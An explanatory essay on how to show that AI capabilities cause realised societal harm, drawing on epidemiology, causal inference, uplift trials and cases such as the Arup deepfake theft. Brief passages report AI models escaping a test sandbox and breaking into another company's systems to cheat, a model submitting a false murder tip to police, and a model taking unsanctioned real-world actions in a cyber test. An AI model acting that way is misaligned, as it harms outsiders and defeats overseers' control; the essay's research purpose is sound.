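# How to show that an AI capability causes societal harm

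## From what a model can do to what happens to people

An AI risk assessment describes what damage an AI system could do and how likely that damage is. AI companies, government institutes and academic groups write these assessments, mostly about general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many tasks, such as writing text, producing code and making images. Most assessments rely on capability tests, which measure what testers can get a model to do, whether or not anyone uses it that way. For example, a test may show that a model can write persuasive scam emails or find flaws in software.

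A test result shows what a model can do, but a claim that AI has caused societal harm also needs evidence of effects in the world. Realised harm is damage already done to people, organisations or institutions, such as stolen money, disrupted systems or votes changed by deception. To attribute it to AI, an assessor has to show that the damage would have been smaller without AI. Epidemiologists, who study the causes of disease in populations, have long faced a similar problem in working out whether a chemical that damages cells in a dish also gives people cancer, and much of their method applies to AI.

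Some designers of capability tests acknowledge the gap between capability and harm. In *FUSE*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested twelve commercial language models on chemical and biological dangers. They measured how much hazardous knowledge each model disclosed, how well it resisted a user who kept pressing, and how usable its answers were once it complied. They write that the result "does not measure realized harm", which also depends on where the model runs, what the user intends and what later filters catch. Even within the test, models with similar knowledge differed markedly in how well they resisted.

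The question matters now because there are confident statements that AI causes harm but little evidence of how much. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that drew on more than 100 experts, opens its chapter on risks by stating that general-purpose AI is "already causing real-world harm". For scams, blackmail and fake sexual images, it also reports that systematic data on frequency and severity remain limited. Most of the evidence comes from databases of individual reported cases, and many victims are too embarrassed to report theirs. The report concludes that it is hard to assess how much AI increases the risk overall. This conclusion is compatible with the opening statement, because documented cases establish that criminals use AI and that their victims lose money, but not how many of those victims a scammer without AI would have reached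 anyway.

### Hazard and risk

Cancer research has established terms for part of this problem. The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, publishes a series of *Monographs* on substances and circumstances that may cause cancer. In the preamble to the series, IARC (2019) defines a cancer hazard as an agent that is capable of causing cancer, and a cancer risk as an estimate of how likely cancer is in people exposed to that agent at a particular level. The agency calls the distinction "fundamental", and in 2019 it changed the series title to refer to identifying "hazards" instead of evaluating "risks". People still confuse the two, and IARC (2024) published an infographic that uses tobacco smoking to explain the difference.

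IARC identifies hazards even where the risk looks low in some settings, because low-level exposure may be widespread and the amount of exposure is unknown in many populations. Both points apply to AI, so a hazard finding can be worth publishing and acting on well before anyone can quantify the risk.

A dangerous capability is a hazard. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, describes capabilities as sources of risk, not as risks in themselves. It argues that benchmarks, the standard sets of test tasks, work best as indicators that a capability exists, and provide little evidence of how likely or consequential its use would be. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) similarly treats a capability score as an input to a risk model, not as its output.

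If anything, the comparison with IARC overstates the strength of the evidence from capability tests. Before IARC classifies an agent, it weighs studies of cancer in humans, experiments on animals and evidence about biological mechanisms. A model's score on a set of questions most resembles the evidence on mechanisms, because it shows that one requirement for a pathway to harm is met.

### Exposure, outcome and counterfactual

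To show that a hazard has led to realised harm, an investigator needs to define an exposure and an outcome. The exposure is the suspected cause as it occurs in the world, here an attacker's use of AI or a person's contact with AI-made content. The outcome is the event it may cause, such as a loss to fraud. The exposure should be defined narrowly because, as Igelström, Craig and colleagues (2022) point out in *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*, when versions of an exposure have different effects, a study can only estimate an average of them. "Use of AI" has many versions, from correcting a scam message's spelling with a chatbot to cloning the voice of the victim's daughter.

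The counterfactual is what would have happened to the same people over the same period without the AI. Nobody can observe it, because a person who received the AI-written email cannot also have received the clumsy human-written one. Igelström and colleagues sort people into four types by what would happen to them with and without the exposure. The "doomed" suffer the outcome either way, the "causative" suffer it only if exposed, and the other two types are people whom the exposure protects and people who are unharmed either way. A doomed victim and a causative victim can have identical bank statements, so investigators compare groups to estimate how often the outcome occurs with and without the exposure. *The Bradford Hill considerations on causality* notes that the statistician Austin Bradford Hill had the same comparison in mind when he asked whether changing the suspected cause would change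 the frequency of the bad event.

Comparing groups can be misleading because a third factor, called a confounder, may affect both AI use and the harm. For example, being well organised may lead a gang both to adopt AI early and to steal more. Gangs that use AI would then steal more than gangs that don't, even if AI had no effect on how much they stole.

In a randomised trial, investigators assign the exposure at random, so the groups are alike on average in everything else, including things nobody thought to measure. In an observational study, they record exposures they did not assign and must deal with confounders through study design or statistical adjustment. Researchers can randomly assign AI access to volunteers who attempt a task, as uplift trials do, but not to criminal gangs. Trials can therefore measure some steps on the way to harm well, but the evidence for the other steps is mostly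 observational.

### The chain from capability to loss

Several steps separate a capability from a loss, and each can fail. Someone who wants to do harm needs access to a version of the model whose safeguards do not stop them. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) represents access as a multiplier on expected harm. The multiplier is 1 for a model the public can use through the developer's interface, and lower for a model behind tighter controls. It can exceed 1 for a model with downloadable weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), because users can copy the model, retrain it and remove its safety layers. These values are illustrative.

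Access matters only if people who intend harm adopt the tool. A fraudster with a script that already works may see no reason to change it. In rare cases, no one who intends harm has to adopt the tool. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), a commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. Models in an internal cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test.

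Adopters then have to make attempts, such as sending an email, placing a call or probing a network. Each attempt meets real defences, such as spam filters, bank checks and suspicious recipients, which a capability test may leave out. A cyberattack usually has to get through several stages, and Anterola and colleagues multiply the chances of success at each stage, given success at the ones before. If each of five stages has a 50% chance of success, about 3% of attacks succeed. An AI that made one of those stages certain to succeed would double the figure to about 6%.

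CSIS describes a biological case in which help with one step did not visibly carry over to the next. In one study, non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In a separate laboratory trial with 153 participants, AI had no significant effect on whether people completed the multistage work. That trial used models from mid-2025 and may have been too small to detect a modest effect, so it provides little evidence about how much later models would help a novice in the lab.

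A successful scam or cyberattack harms people only if it causes a loss. A bank may reverse the fraudulent payment, and a company with good backups may restore its files in an afternoon.

The last step is to subtract displacement, which is AI-assisted harm that replaces harm that would have happened by other means. Criminologists face a similar problem when policing moves crime instead of preventing it. In an example from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, a target area has 100 fewer crimes but a comparison area has 50 more because of the move, so the net reduction is 50. The same calculation applies to AI, except that displacement lowers the estimate of harm rather than the estimate of benefit. The Australian Institute of Criminology's *Electronic crime displacement* lists six things that can shift: the place, the time, the target, the method, the type of crime and the perpetrator.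 For AI, the obvious shift is in method, as when a scammer replaces hand-written emails with generated ones. A shift of perpetrator matters too, since a victim whom one gang misses may be harmed by another. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing warns that displacement is sometimes undetectable, for instance when offenders move into internet fraud.

Anterola and colleagues compress the later steps into one product:

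expected harm = number of attempts × probability of success × harm per success

AI's contribution is this product with AI minus the product without it, summed over all the kinds of attack being considered. AI can change any of the three factors. The sum accounts for displacement only if it includes both the kinds of attack that criminals stop using and the kinds they switch to.

### A worked example

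Suppose scammers make a million approaches in a year, 0.1% succeed, and each victim loses $2,000. That gives 1,000 victims and $2 million in losses. Now suppose a randomised trial finds that AI doubles the success rate of an approach. This does not by itself show that total fraud has doubled.

But scammers use AI in only 10% of their approaches. The 900,000 approaches without AI succeed 0.1% of the time and produce 900 victims. The 100,000 with AI succeed 0.2% of the time and produce 200. The total is 1,100 victims and $2.2 million, a rise of 10%.

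Displacement reduces the increase further. If half of the 100 added victims would have lost the same sum to another scam, AI has added 50 victims and $100,000 in losses, a rise of 5%. An incident database that caught every AI-assisted scam would hold 200 cases. Assuming the AI version fools everyone the human version would have fooled, 100 of those victims would have fallen for the same approach without AI, 50 would have fallen for another scam, and 50 would not have been scammed.

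The same records could also arise if AI had no effect. Suppose skilled gangs who had always succeeded 0.2% of the time made all 100,000 AI-assisted approaches. The year's figures would still show 200 victims of AI-assisted scams and 900 others, and AI-assisted approaches would still look twice as effective, but taking the AI away would have spared nobody. The gangs' skill is the confounder, and counting more AI-assisted cases would not reveal it.

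Every correction so far has reduced the doubling found in the trial, but accounting for the number of messages sent can increase the estimated effect. A trial that compares one AI-written message with one human-written message holds that number fixed, yet much of AI's value to a scammer is that it makes messages easier to write. The table keeps the doubled success rate and assumes that scammers who use AI send more messages.

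| Case | Approaches with AI | Victims | Losses | Rise | Rise if half the added harm is displaced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 0 | 1,000 | $2.0 million | – | – |
| AI users send as many as before | 100,000 | 1,100 | $2.2 million | 10% | 5% |
| AI users send three times as many | 300,000 | 1,500 | $3.0 million | 50% | 25% |
| AI users send ten times as many | 1,000,000 | 2,900 | $5.8 million | 190% | 95% |

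In general, the proportional rise is *p* × (*v* × *r* − 1) × (1 − *d*), where *p* is the share of approaches that switch to AI, *v* is the factor by which their number grows, *r* is the factor by which their success rate grows, and *d* is the share of the added harm that is displaced. If AI doubles the success rate, as in the trial, and there is 10% adoption and no displacement, total fraud more than doubles once *v* exceeds 5.5. The formula assumes that the success rate doesn't fall as the number of approaches grows. It may fall, because filters improve, recipients grow wary and fewer likely victims remain.

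*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of cyberattack and separates a better chance of success per attack ("efficacy uplift") from a larger number of attacks ("volume uplift"). Its inputs are estimates from experts and from language models playing the part of experts, and it presents the results as illustrations, not forecasts. When nine cybersecurity experts assessed one ransomware scenario, their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack, varied much more than their estimates of probabilities. Part of the difference may arise because a probability cannot exceed 1. But the data are also poor. Attackers publish little and mostly reveal their successes, so nobody has a reliable count of failed attempts. Expert opinion is therefore least reliable on some of the factors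 that a trial of single messages leaves out.

Actual losses offer a rough check on such models. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) proposes that builders review a model if it predicts a tenfold rise in damage but yearly estimates of real harm show no effect. This check would catch a gross error, but it could easily miss a rise of 5% or 10%, as in the first cases above, because ordinary yearly changes in crime, reporting and defences could hide it.

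## Did AI cause this case, raise the rate, or account for the total?

The statement "AI causes fraud" can mean several things. It may mean that a particular company would still have its money if the thieves had not used AI, which is a claim of specific causation. It may mean that AI raises the rate of fraud in a population, which is a claim of general causation. Or it may be about the attributable fraction, the share of all fraud that would not have occurred without AI.

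Evidence for one of these claims may not establish the others. A well-documented theft involving AI does not show whether AI raised the rate of theft, and a study showing that AI raises fraud by a tenth does not identify which victims were defrauded because of AI. Courts separate the first two claims in lawsuits over toxic substances, where a claimant usually has to prove both that the substance causes the disease in people generally and that it caused the claimant's own disease.

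### From relative risk to a share of cases

The relative risk (RR) is the frequency of an outcome among the exposed divided by its frequency among the unexposed. Suppose criminals make 1,000 fraud attempts and use AI in 300 of them. Attempts succeed 10% of the time without AI and 15% with it, so the RR is 1.5. Assume for now that there is no confounding and that the criminals would have made the same 1,000 attempts without AI.

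The 700 attempts without AI produce 70 victims and the 300 with AI produce 45, for a total of 115. Without AI, those 300 attempts would have produced 30 victims, so AI added 15. In the table, *p* is the share of attempts that use AI, here 0.3.

| Question | Formula | Victims | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What share of cases involved AI? | *p* × RR / (1 + *p*(RR − 1)) | 45 of 115 | 39% |
| What share of all cases would not have occurred without AI? | *p*(RR − 1) / (1 + *p*(RR − 1)) | 15 of 115 | 13% |
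| If a case involved AI, how likely is it that AI made the difference? | (RR − 1) / RR | 15 of 45 | 33% |

The 13% is the population attributable fraction, and the 33% is the probability of causation, which some compensation schemes use. South Korea, for example, has calculated it since 2005 for workers whose cancer may come from radiation, according to *Probability of causation for occupational cancer after exposure to ionizing radiation* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2018).

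AI was therefore involved in 39% of these frauds, which is three times the share it caused. If AI made no difference to whether a fraud succeeded, it would still be involved in 30% of them. Tallies of complaints that mention AI, such as the FBI's, measure involvement.

The attributable fraction is also easy to confuse with the proportional rise calculated in the previous section. Here AI raises the number of victims from 100 to 115, so the proportional rise is 15% (15/100) and the attributable fraction is 13% (15/115).

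The formulas compare one attempt with another, so they leave out the effect of extra attempts that happen only because AI made them easier. In one of the earlier cases, scammers who adopted AI sent three times as many messages, and AI doubled the success rate. AI messages made up 25% of the total, so the formula gives an attributable fraction of 20%. But 500 of the 1,500 victims, a third, would not have lost money without AI.

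Attributable fractions for different causes also can't be added to find the share of cases that removing all the causes would prevent. In an example from *Attributing the burden of cancer at work*, two exposures that never occur in the same person have fractions of 16.7% and 37.5%. These sum to 54%, but removing both exposures would prevent only about 44% of cases. When causes work together, the sum can exceed 100%. If a type of theft always requires both a stolen customer list and a cloned voice, removing either would prevent every such theft, so each has an attributable fraction of 100%.

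A figure of 13% for AI therefore does not mean that everything else accounts for 87%. *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* describes the same mistake in breast cancer research, where people have taken a fraction of about 25% for the major risk factors to mean that the other 75% of cases have no known cause.

### Why the probability of causation may be too low

The computer scientist Judea Pearl uses the term "probability of necessity" for the chance that, when an exposure and an event both occurred, the event would not have happened without the exposure. It equals (RR − 1)/RR, where RR is the risk ratio, only if there is no confounding and the exposure never prevents the outcome. The second condition might not hold for AI, because a polished AI-written message could put off someone who would have trusted a clumsier one.

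Suppose an ordinary message would fool 10 people in a group of 100 and an AI-written one fools 15. If the 15 include all of the 10, AI made the difference for five of the 15, or 33%. If four of the 10 would have resisted the AI-written message, AI made the difference for nine of the 15, or 60%. If the two messages fool entirely different people, AI made the difference for all 15, or 100%. The risk ratio (RR) is 1.5 in every case, so the RR alone shows only that AI made the difference for at least 33% of the people it fooled.

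*Epidemiological evidence in law*, a comment on a South Korean Supreme Court decision about smoking and lung cancer, concludes that an RR above 2 puts the probability of causation above 50% if the claimant is typical of the people studied. But an RR below 2 does not show that the probability is below 50%.

An exposure can also make a case occur earlier without changing the total by the end of the study. The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins distinguished excess cases from etiologic cases. An excess case would not have occurred by the end of the study period without the exposure. An etiologic case is any case in which the exposure played a causal part, even if it only brought the event forward.

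*Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective* (Gatto and Campbell, 2010) illustrates the difference with an invented study of 100 pairs of people who are identical except that one member of each pair has a certain gene deletion. After 12 years, five people with the deletion and three without it have liver cancer. The RR is 1.7, which gives a probability of causation of 40%. But the deletion contributed to three of the five cancers, or 60%. One of those three people would have developed cancer later in the study from other causes, as that person's counterpart did. Counting cases per year of observation does not help, because the ratio of the two rates is also 1.7.

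The formula can even give zero when the exposure caused a death. *Years of Life Lost due to exposure* gives an example with two exposed people and their unexposed twins. One exposed person dies early, that person's twin dies later but still within the study, and the other pair survive. Each group has one death, so the RR is 1. In real data, nobody knows how many cases an exposure merely hastened, and *Causal models in epidemiology* concludes that the standard methods generally understate the causal share by an unknown amount.

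Displacement has the same effect in fraud. A scammer might use an AI-written email to empty a pensioner's account in March, when a telephone scammer would otherwise have emptied it in October. The email caused the loss, but the pensioner is not an excess case because the year's total would have been the same without AI.

In the previous section's main example, AI text deceived 200 people, but only 50 of them would have kept their money without that text. Someone estimating how much fraud a restriction on AI could prevent would count those 50. A prosecutor may care about all 200, because a thief is still guilty even if someone else would otherwise have stolen the money.

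Lawyers usually test causation by asking whether the harm would have occurred "but for" the defendant's act. This test is hard to apply to the pensioner's case because the answer depends on whether "the harm" means losing the money in March or losing it at all. Philosophers call this pre-emption, which means that one cause produces the effect before a backup cause can.

In overdetermination, two sufficient causes act at the same time. Suppose one attacker enters a company's network through a flaw that an AI found, another logs in with a stolen password, and both wipe the same files at the same moment. If either attack had not happened, the other would still have destroyed the files. Under the but-for test, neither attack counts as a cause, even though together they caused the loss. An assessor can state that the AI-assisted attack was sufficient to cause the damage, but not that the company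 would have kept its files without it.

### The Arup theft: a certain loss, an uncertain counterfactual

In January 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, sent thieves HK$200 million (US$25.6 million) after a video call with a deepfake (an AI-generated imitation) of the firm's chief financial officer. The Hong Kong government's *LCQ9*, a written answer to a legislator, describes the method without naming the firm. A phishing email, supposedly from the officer, invited the employee to a group call about confidential transactions. Police believe the thieves made the video beforehand from public clips, so there was no real interaction on the call. The thieves ended the call on a pretext and sent further payment instructions by instant message. The Standard reported that the employee made 15 transfers to five accounts within a week. Arup later confirmed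 that "fake voices and images were used", according to Computing's *Deepfake fraud costs engineering giant Arup £20m*.

The loss is certain, and AI was almost certainly used. But nobody can observe how the employee would have responded to the email and messages without the fake call. Fortune (2024) reported that he put aside initial suspicions before he paid. If he did so because of the call, he probably would not have paid without the use of AI.

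However, much of the scheme needed no AI. Criminals were impersonating executives by email long before deepfakes, and these thieves also used email and WhatsApp to make their story more credible. Without a deepfake, they might have tried a telephone call, or a video call with edited footage and a bad connection. The loss could then have been anywhere between zero and HK$200 million, since the employee might, for example, have made two transfers and then checked with London.

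Some evidence could narrow the range. The messages might show what the employee had agreed to before the call. Police said the thieves had also told other employees to join the call, so any who were invited but never saw the video would form a small comparison group.

One theft, however large, cannot show that deepfakes raised the rate of fraud. The legislator who questioned the government cited a study that had reportedly found a tenfold rise in deepfake scams in Hong Kong over a year. The police had counted deepfake cases separately since 2023 and had recorded three by the end of May 2024. The Arup theft accounted for about 98% of the money involved, and the other two cases involved HK$200,000 and nearly HK$4 million. Three cases are too few to reveal a trend, and the total depends almost entirely on one employee's decisions in one week.

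### The Philadelphia tip: a documented cause, a slight harm

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a model made by Anthropic, submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* that the model was generating example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carrying them out. It wrote "I may have information regarding this case" and claimed to recall seeing someone near the scene who matched the description. Anthropic's instructions forbade logging in, opening accounts, buying things, giving personal data and sending anything destructive, but not submitting forms.

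The counterfactual is much easier in the Philadelphia case, because no scammer with a backup plan was involved and there is no reason to think that anyone else would have sent the same invented tip that night. Höfler (2005), in *Causal inference based on counterfactuals*, points out that a single observation can rarely show what caused an outcome, but makes an exception for ballistic evidence that matches a bullet to a gun. The Philadelphia evidence is of that kind. The Associated Press (2026), in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide case*, reports that Anthropic traced the submission to its model and the police then found it in the website's tip records.

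The realised harm was slight because the tip went to spam and never reached homicide investigators. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the incidents the company had identified as having "minimal real-world impact". The police objected to the delay. Anthropic found the submission on 28 September and told them on 7 October, more than eleven weeks after the tip was sent. A tip that got through could have wasted detectives' time or given a family false hope, but those are hazards, not realised harms. The police did not explain why the tip went to spam, so it is unclear how reliably the site would stop another such tip.

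### Grading the cases as if they were drug reactions

Doctors face a similar problem when a patient falls ill after taking a medicine, and they have standard scales for judging whether the medicine caused the illness. The Naranjo scale, which Naranjo and colleagues published in 1981, has ten questions. A total score of 9 or more classifies a drug reaction as "definite", 5 to 8 as "probable", 1 to 4 as "possible", and 0 or less as "doubtful".

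The table applies the scale to both cases, treating AI as the drug and the harm as the reaction. The harm is the loss of money at Arup and the arrival of a false tip in Philadelphia. Questions without an answer score zero.

| Naranjo question, in brief | Yes / no | Arup | Philadelphia |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Are there earlier conclusive reports of this reaction? | +1 / 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Did the event come after the drug? | +2 / −1 | +2 | +2 |
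| Did the patient improve after stopping the drug? | +1 / 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Did the reaction return when the patient took the drug again? | +2 / −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Could other causes have produced it on their own? | −1 / +2 | −1 | +2 |
| Did the reaction return with a placebo? | −1 / +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Did tests find the drug at a toxic concentration? | +1 / 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Did the severity change with the dose? | +1 / 0 | 0 | 0 |
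| Had the patient reacted to similar drugs before? | +1 / 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Does objective evidence confirm the event? | +1 / 0 | +1 | +1 |
| Total | | 2 (possible) | 5 (probable) |

Some of these scores are debatable. A generous assessor might give each case a point for earlier reports and another for proof that AI was present, but neither grade would change. The question about other causes matters more. If investigators could show that the email and messages would have failed without the video, Arup's score on that question would go from −1 to +2, raising its total to 5, the same as Philadelphia's. The scale measures confidence about the cause and ignores severity, so a case involving a form in a spam folder can score higher than one in which HK$200 million was lost.

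The other common scale, from the World Health Organization and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre (WHO-UMC), uses judgement instead of points. Its main categories run from "certain" through "probable" and "possible" to "unlikely". Arup would be "possible", because the timing fits but other explanations remain. Philadelphia is harder to classify. The evidence seems good enough for "certain", but both "certain" and "probable" require a plausible response when the patient stops taking the drug, and there is no such response to observe when the model submitted a form only once.

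The Naranjo scale has the same problem with one-off events, because its questions about stopping the drug, restarting it, giving a placebo and changing the dose have no answer. The best possible answers to the other six questions add up to 8, one point short of "definite". The question about toxic concentrations doesn't carry over to AI either, since nobody has established how much exposure to AI is enough to deceive an accountant.

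Rechallenge, the medical term for restarting a drug, makes little sense for a fraud victim, who will be warier the second time. It works better for testing what a model tends to do, because investigators can rerun the model from the same starting point with no memory of the last attempt. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a cybersecurity test in which another of its models, Claude Mythos 5, took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. Nine occurrences are unlikely to be a fluke, and they give a rate for those conditions, which included internet access and disabled cyber safeguards. To learn which condition mattered, investigators would have to change one at a time and rerun the test.

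The question about other causes has to change for deliberate crimes because, unlike a disease, a thief without a deepfake may well look for another way to get the money. The assessor has to ask what these particular offenders would have done without AI, how likely that was to work, and how much they would have taken.

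## What counts as AI's added effect: marginal risk and uplift trials

Whether AI caused the Arup loss depends on what the thieves would have done without a deepfake. Someone assessing a new model has to ask the same question about everyone who might misuse it, and decide which other tools those people would use. Marginal risk is the risk that AI adds beyond what the tools already available, called the baseline, make possible. Readers can't interpret a figure for marginal risk unless the assessor names those tools.

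Suppose a novice using a new model has a 10% chance of completing a harmful task. The table gives invented chances for the same novice using other tools.

| Baseline | Chance with the baseline | Added by the new model | Ratio | What the comparison measures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No tools | 1% | 9 points | 10 | The effect of having any help |
| Search engine without AI | 4% | 6 points | 2.5 | The effect of AI |
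| Last year's model | 8% | 2 points | 1.25 | The effect of a year's progress |
| Best freely downloadable model | 9% | 1 point | 1.1 | The effect of releasing this model |

To measure how much harm AI causes, an assessor needs the search-engine comparison, because there the novice has everything except AI. A developer deciding whether to release the model may care more about the comparison with a downloadable model, which the novice could use instead. The figures would also differ for another offender. According to CSIS, the same model may help one offender a lot and another not at all, depending on the skills, money and equipment each already has.

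The ratio can mislead on its own. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating added risk in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. Some harms also have no baseline. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* gives the example of an AI system escaping human control, which could not happen without AI.

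### From open models to company policies

The idea of marginal risk entered AI policy largely through an argument about downloadable models. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) asked how much risk such models add beyond the risk from existing technology. For several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, they found too little research to tell.

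The US National Institute of Standards and Technology later took the same approach in its draft guidelines for developers, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), which cover the "additional or novel misuse risk that a model introduces". The guidelines warn that offenders may already have tools that suit them better than a model.

AI companies use marginal risk in their safety frameworks, the policies that set out when a model needs stronger safeguards, but they measure it against different baselines. In June 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reported that Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline when it first assessed a model, before considering safeguards. Amazon compared its models with public research and existing tools, and Microsoft included downloadable models in its comparison.

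Meta's framework came closest to a legal test of causation. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model reached Meta's critical threshold if a threat scenario "would not occur without this particular model". This is a but-for test, which fails when an outcome is overdetermined. If either of two available models would be enough for an attack, neither meets the test, because the attack could still occur with the other.

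Williams and colleagues found that, as of October 2025, at least six of the 13 organisations with safety frameworks took competitors' models into account. OpenAI, for example, allowed itself to relax its safeguards if a competitor released a similarly capable model with weaker ones. It could do so only if the overall risk of severe harm did not rise meaningfully and its own safeguards stayed stronger than the competitor's.

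### An uplift trial, step by step

An uplift trial measures how much better people perform a task with AI than without it. For example, in the 153-person laboratory trial mentioned earlier, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks' hands-on experience of the relevant methods. Everyone received four hours of training in using language models, so the trial tested the effect of access to AI rather than the effect of the training.

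An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 people to have access to AI and 76 to go without it. Random assignment guards against confounders such as talent and determination.

Both groups could use the web, including YouTube. The comparison group's devices blocked AI tools, even the AI summaries in search results, so this group matches the search-engine baseline from the table. The AI group could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers switched off.

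The participants worked alone for eight weeks on five laboratory tasks that together model the production of a virus. The investigators had registered the main outcome, completion of the three core tasks, in advance. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The main analysis included everyone assigned to a group and counted the 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions as failures. Excluding them would weaken the randomisation, since having AI might affect who stays. The choice affected the result for growing cells, one of the core tasks. Among everyone assigned, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, a difference that chance could plausibly explain (p = 0.059). Among those who attended nearly every session, 80% succeeded with AI and 63% without (p = 0.025). This looks more convincing, but the comparison is no longer between the full groups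 that were randomly assigned.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with any effect from AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6.

Written tests had suggested a much clearer benefit. Leading models outperform experts on several biology benchmarks, and *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that AI also helps novices with such tests, raising their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. On a virology benchmark that Hong and colleagues had used to help choose their models, novices scored 0.28 with AI and 0.05 without.

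Several things may explain why so little of this carried over to the laboratory. The models often gave wrong technical answers, which are hard for a novice to recognise. Some of the work depends on seeing how a procedure is done, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Participants may also have used the models poorly, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for analysis.

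AI may still have helped novices despite the null result. Before the trial, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of people would complete the core tasks without AI and 27% with it. Only 5.2% of those with AI did so, which is strong evidence against the 27% prediction. But the predicted ratio of 2.25 lies within the trial's confidence interval, so the trial is only weak evidence against the prediction that AI would more than double novices' chances. When the investigators pooled all five tasks in an unplanned analysis, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

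### Small samples and disputed standards

Most published uplift studies are much smaller. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) reviews nine evaluations of whether models help people with harmful tasks, eight of them by AI companies. Three had ten or fewer people or teams in each group, and four gave no sample size. Four gave no figure for the effect, and only one released its data. The review also criticises missing control conditions, and tasks and scoring methods too different for the results to be combined.

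Vaccaro and colleagues recommend comparing at least three conditions: people with ordinary tools, people with AI, and AI alone. The AI-alone condition helps show whether participants contribute anything or just pass on the model's answer. Their proposed main measure is the uplift ratio, performance with AI divided by performance without it. If nobody succeeds without AI, the ratio is infinite, and they treat this as a sign that the model has given people a new capability. In a small study, however, an infinite ratio could easily be due to chance. If the true success rate without AI were 6.6%, more than half of comparison groups of eight people would have no successes.

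*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets out 33 guidelines, which nobody has yet tested in practice. Several address problems specific to AI. People in the comparison group may secretly use AI, which shrinks the measured difference, and a developer may update the model partway through. In the laboratory trial, four people in the comparison group admitted occasional AI use, although excluding them did not change the conclusions. The AI group also gained access to two new models during the last four weeks.

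The two publications differ on which error is worse. Vaccaro and colleagues worry more about missing a dangerous model, so they accept the usual significance threshold (p below 0.05) and ask for a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that matters for safety. The guidelines recommend p below 0.005 before anyone makes a new causal claim, because false alarms could set bad precedents in a young field.

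This affects how many people a trial needs. Suppose 6.6% of people succeed without AI. By a standard formula, a trial needs about 425 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate at the usual threshold, and about 680 at the stricter one. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest a fivefold gain as an example of the smallest effect worth detecting, and a trial with about 50 people in each group would have a 95% chance of detecting that. The laboratory trial was large enough by this standard, and its confidence interval rules out a fivefold gain. The standard would be far too lax for fraud, because a doubling of scammers' success could cost victims billions.

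### From a trial to the population

Suppose a larger trial found that AI doubles people's success at a task. To conclude that AI doubles the resulting harm, an assessor must assume that the participants resemble real offenders, that the task is what holds offenders back, that defenders do not adapt, that offenders adopt the tool, and that one offender's gain is not another's loss. If any assumption is false, the estimate may be too high or too low.

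Real offenders are often more skilled than trial participants. A gang that already knows how to break into networks may gain little from advice that would greatly help a novice, so a trial of novices could overstate AI's effect. Such a trial could also understate the effect, because experts can recognise a model's mistakes and ask it better questions. In Hong and colleagues' trial, participants could not ask another person for help. This rule probably inflates the estimate, because an offender with a knowledgeable friend needs AI less. NIST notes that developers may be unable to reproduce an offender's time, resources and expertise, and that realistic imitation may be dangerous or unethical.

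Even for a typical offender, success at one task may not matter much. If a gang's main difficulty is moving stolen money, better phishing emails will add little to what it steals, and a trial of email-writing will overstate AI's effect on the thefts. A trial of a single task can also miss AI's help with the others. If a crime has five stages and AI makes success at each one 1.3 times as likely, the whole crime becomes about 3.7 times as likely to succeed. The laboratory trial provides no evidence about AI's effect on obtaining materials or setting up a laboratory, because it left out those steps. Experiments on persuasion and romance scams avoid part of this problem by measuring how the target responds.

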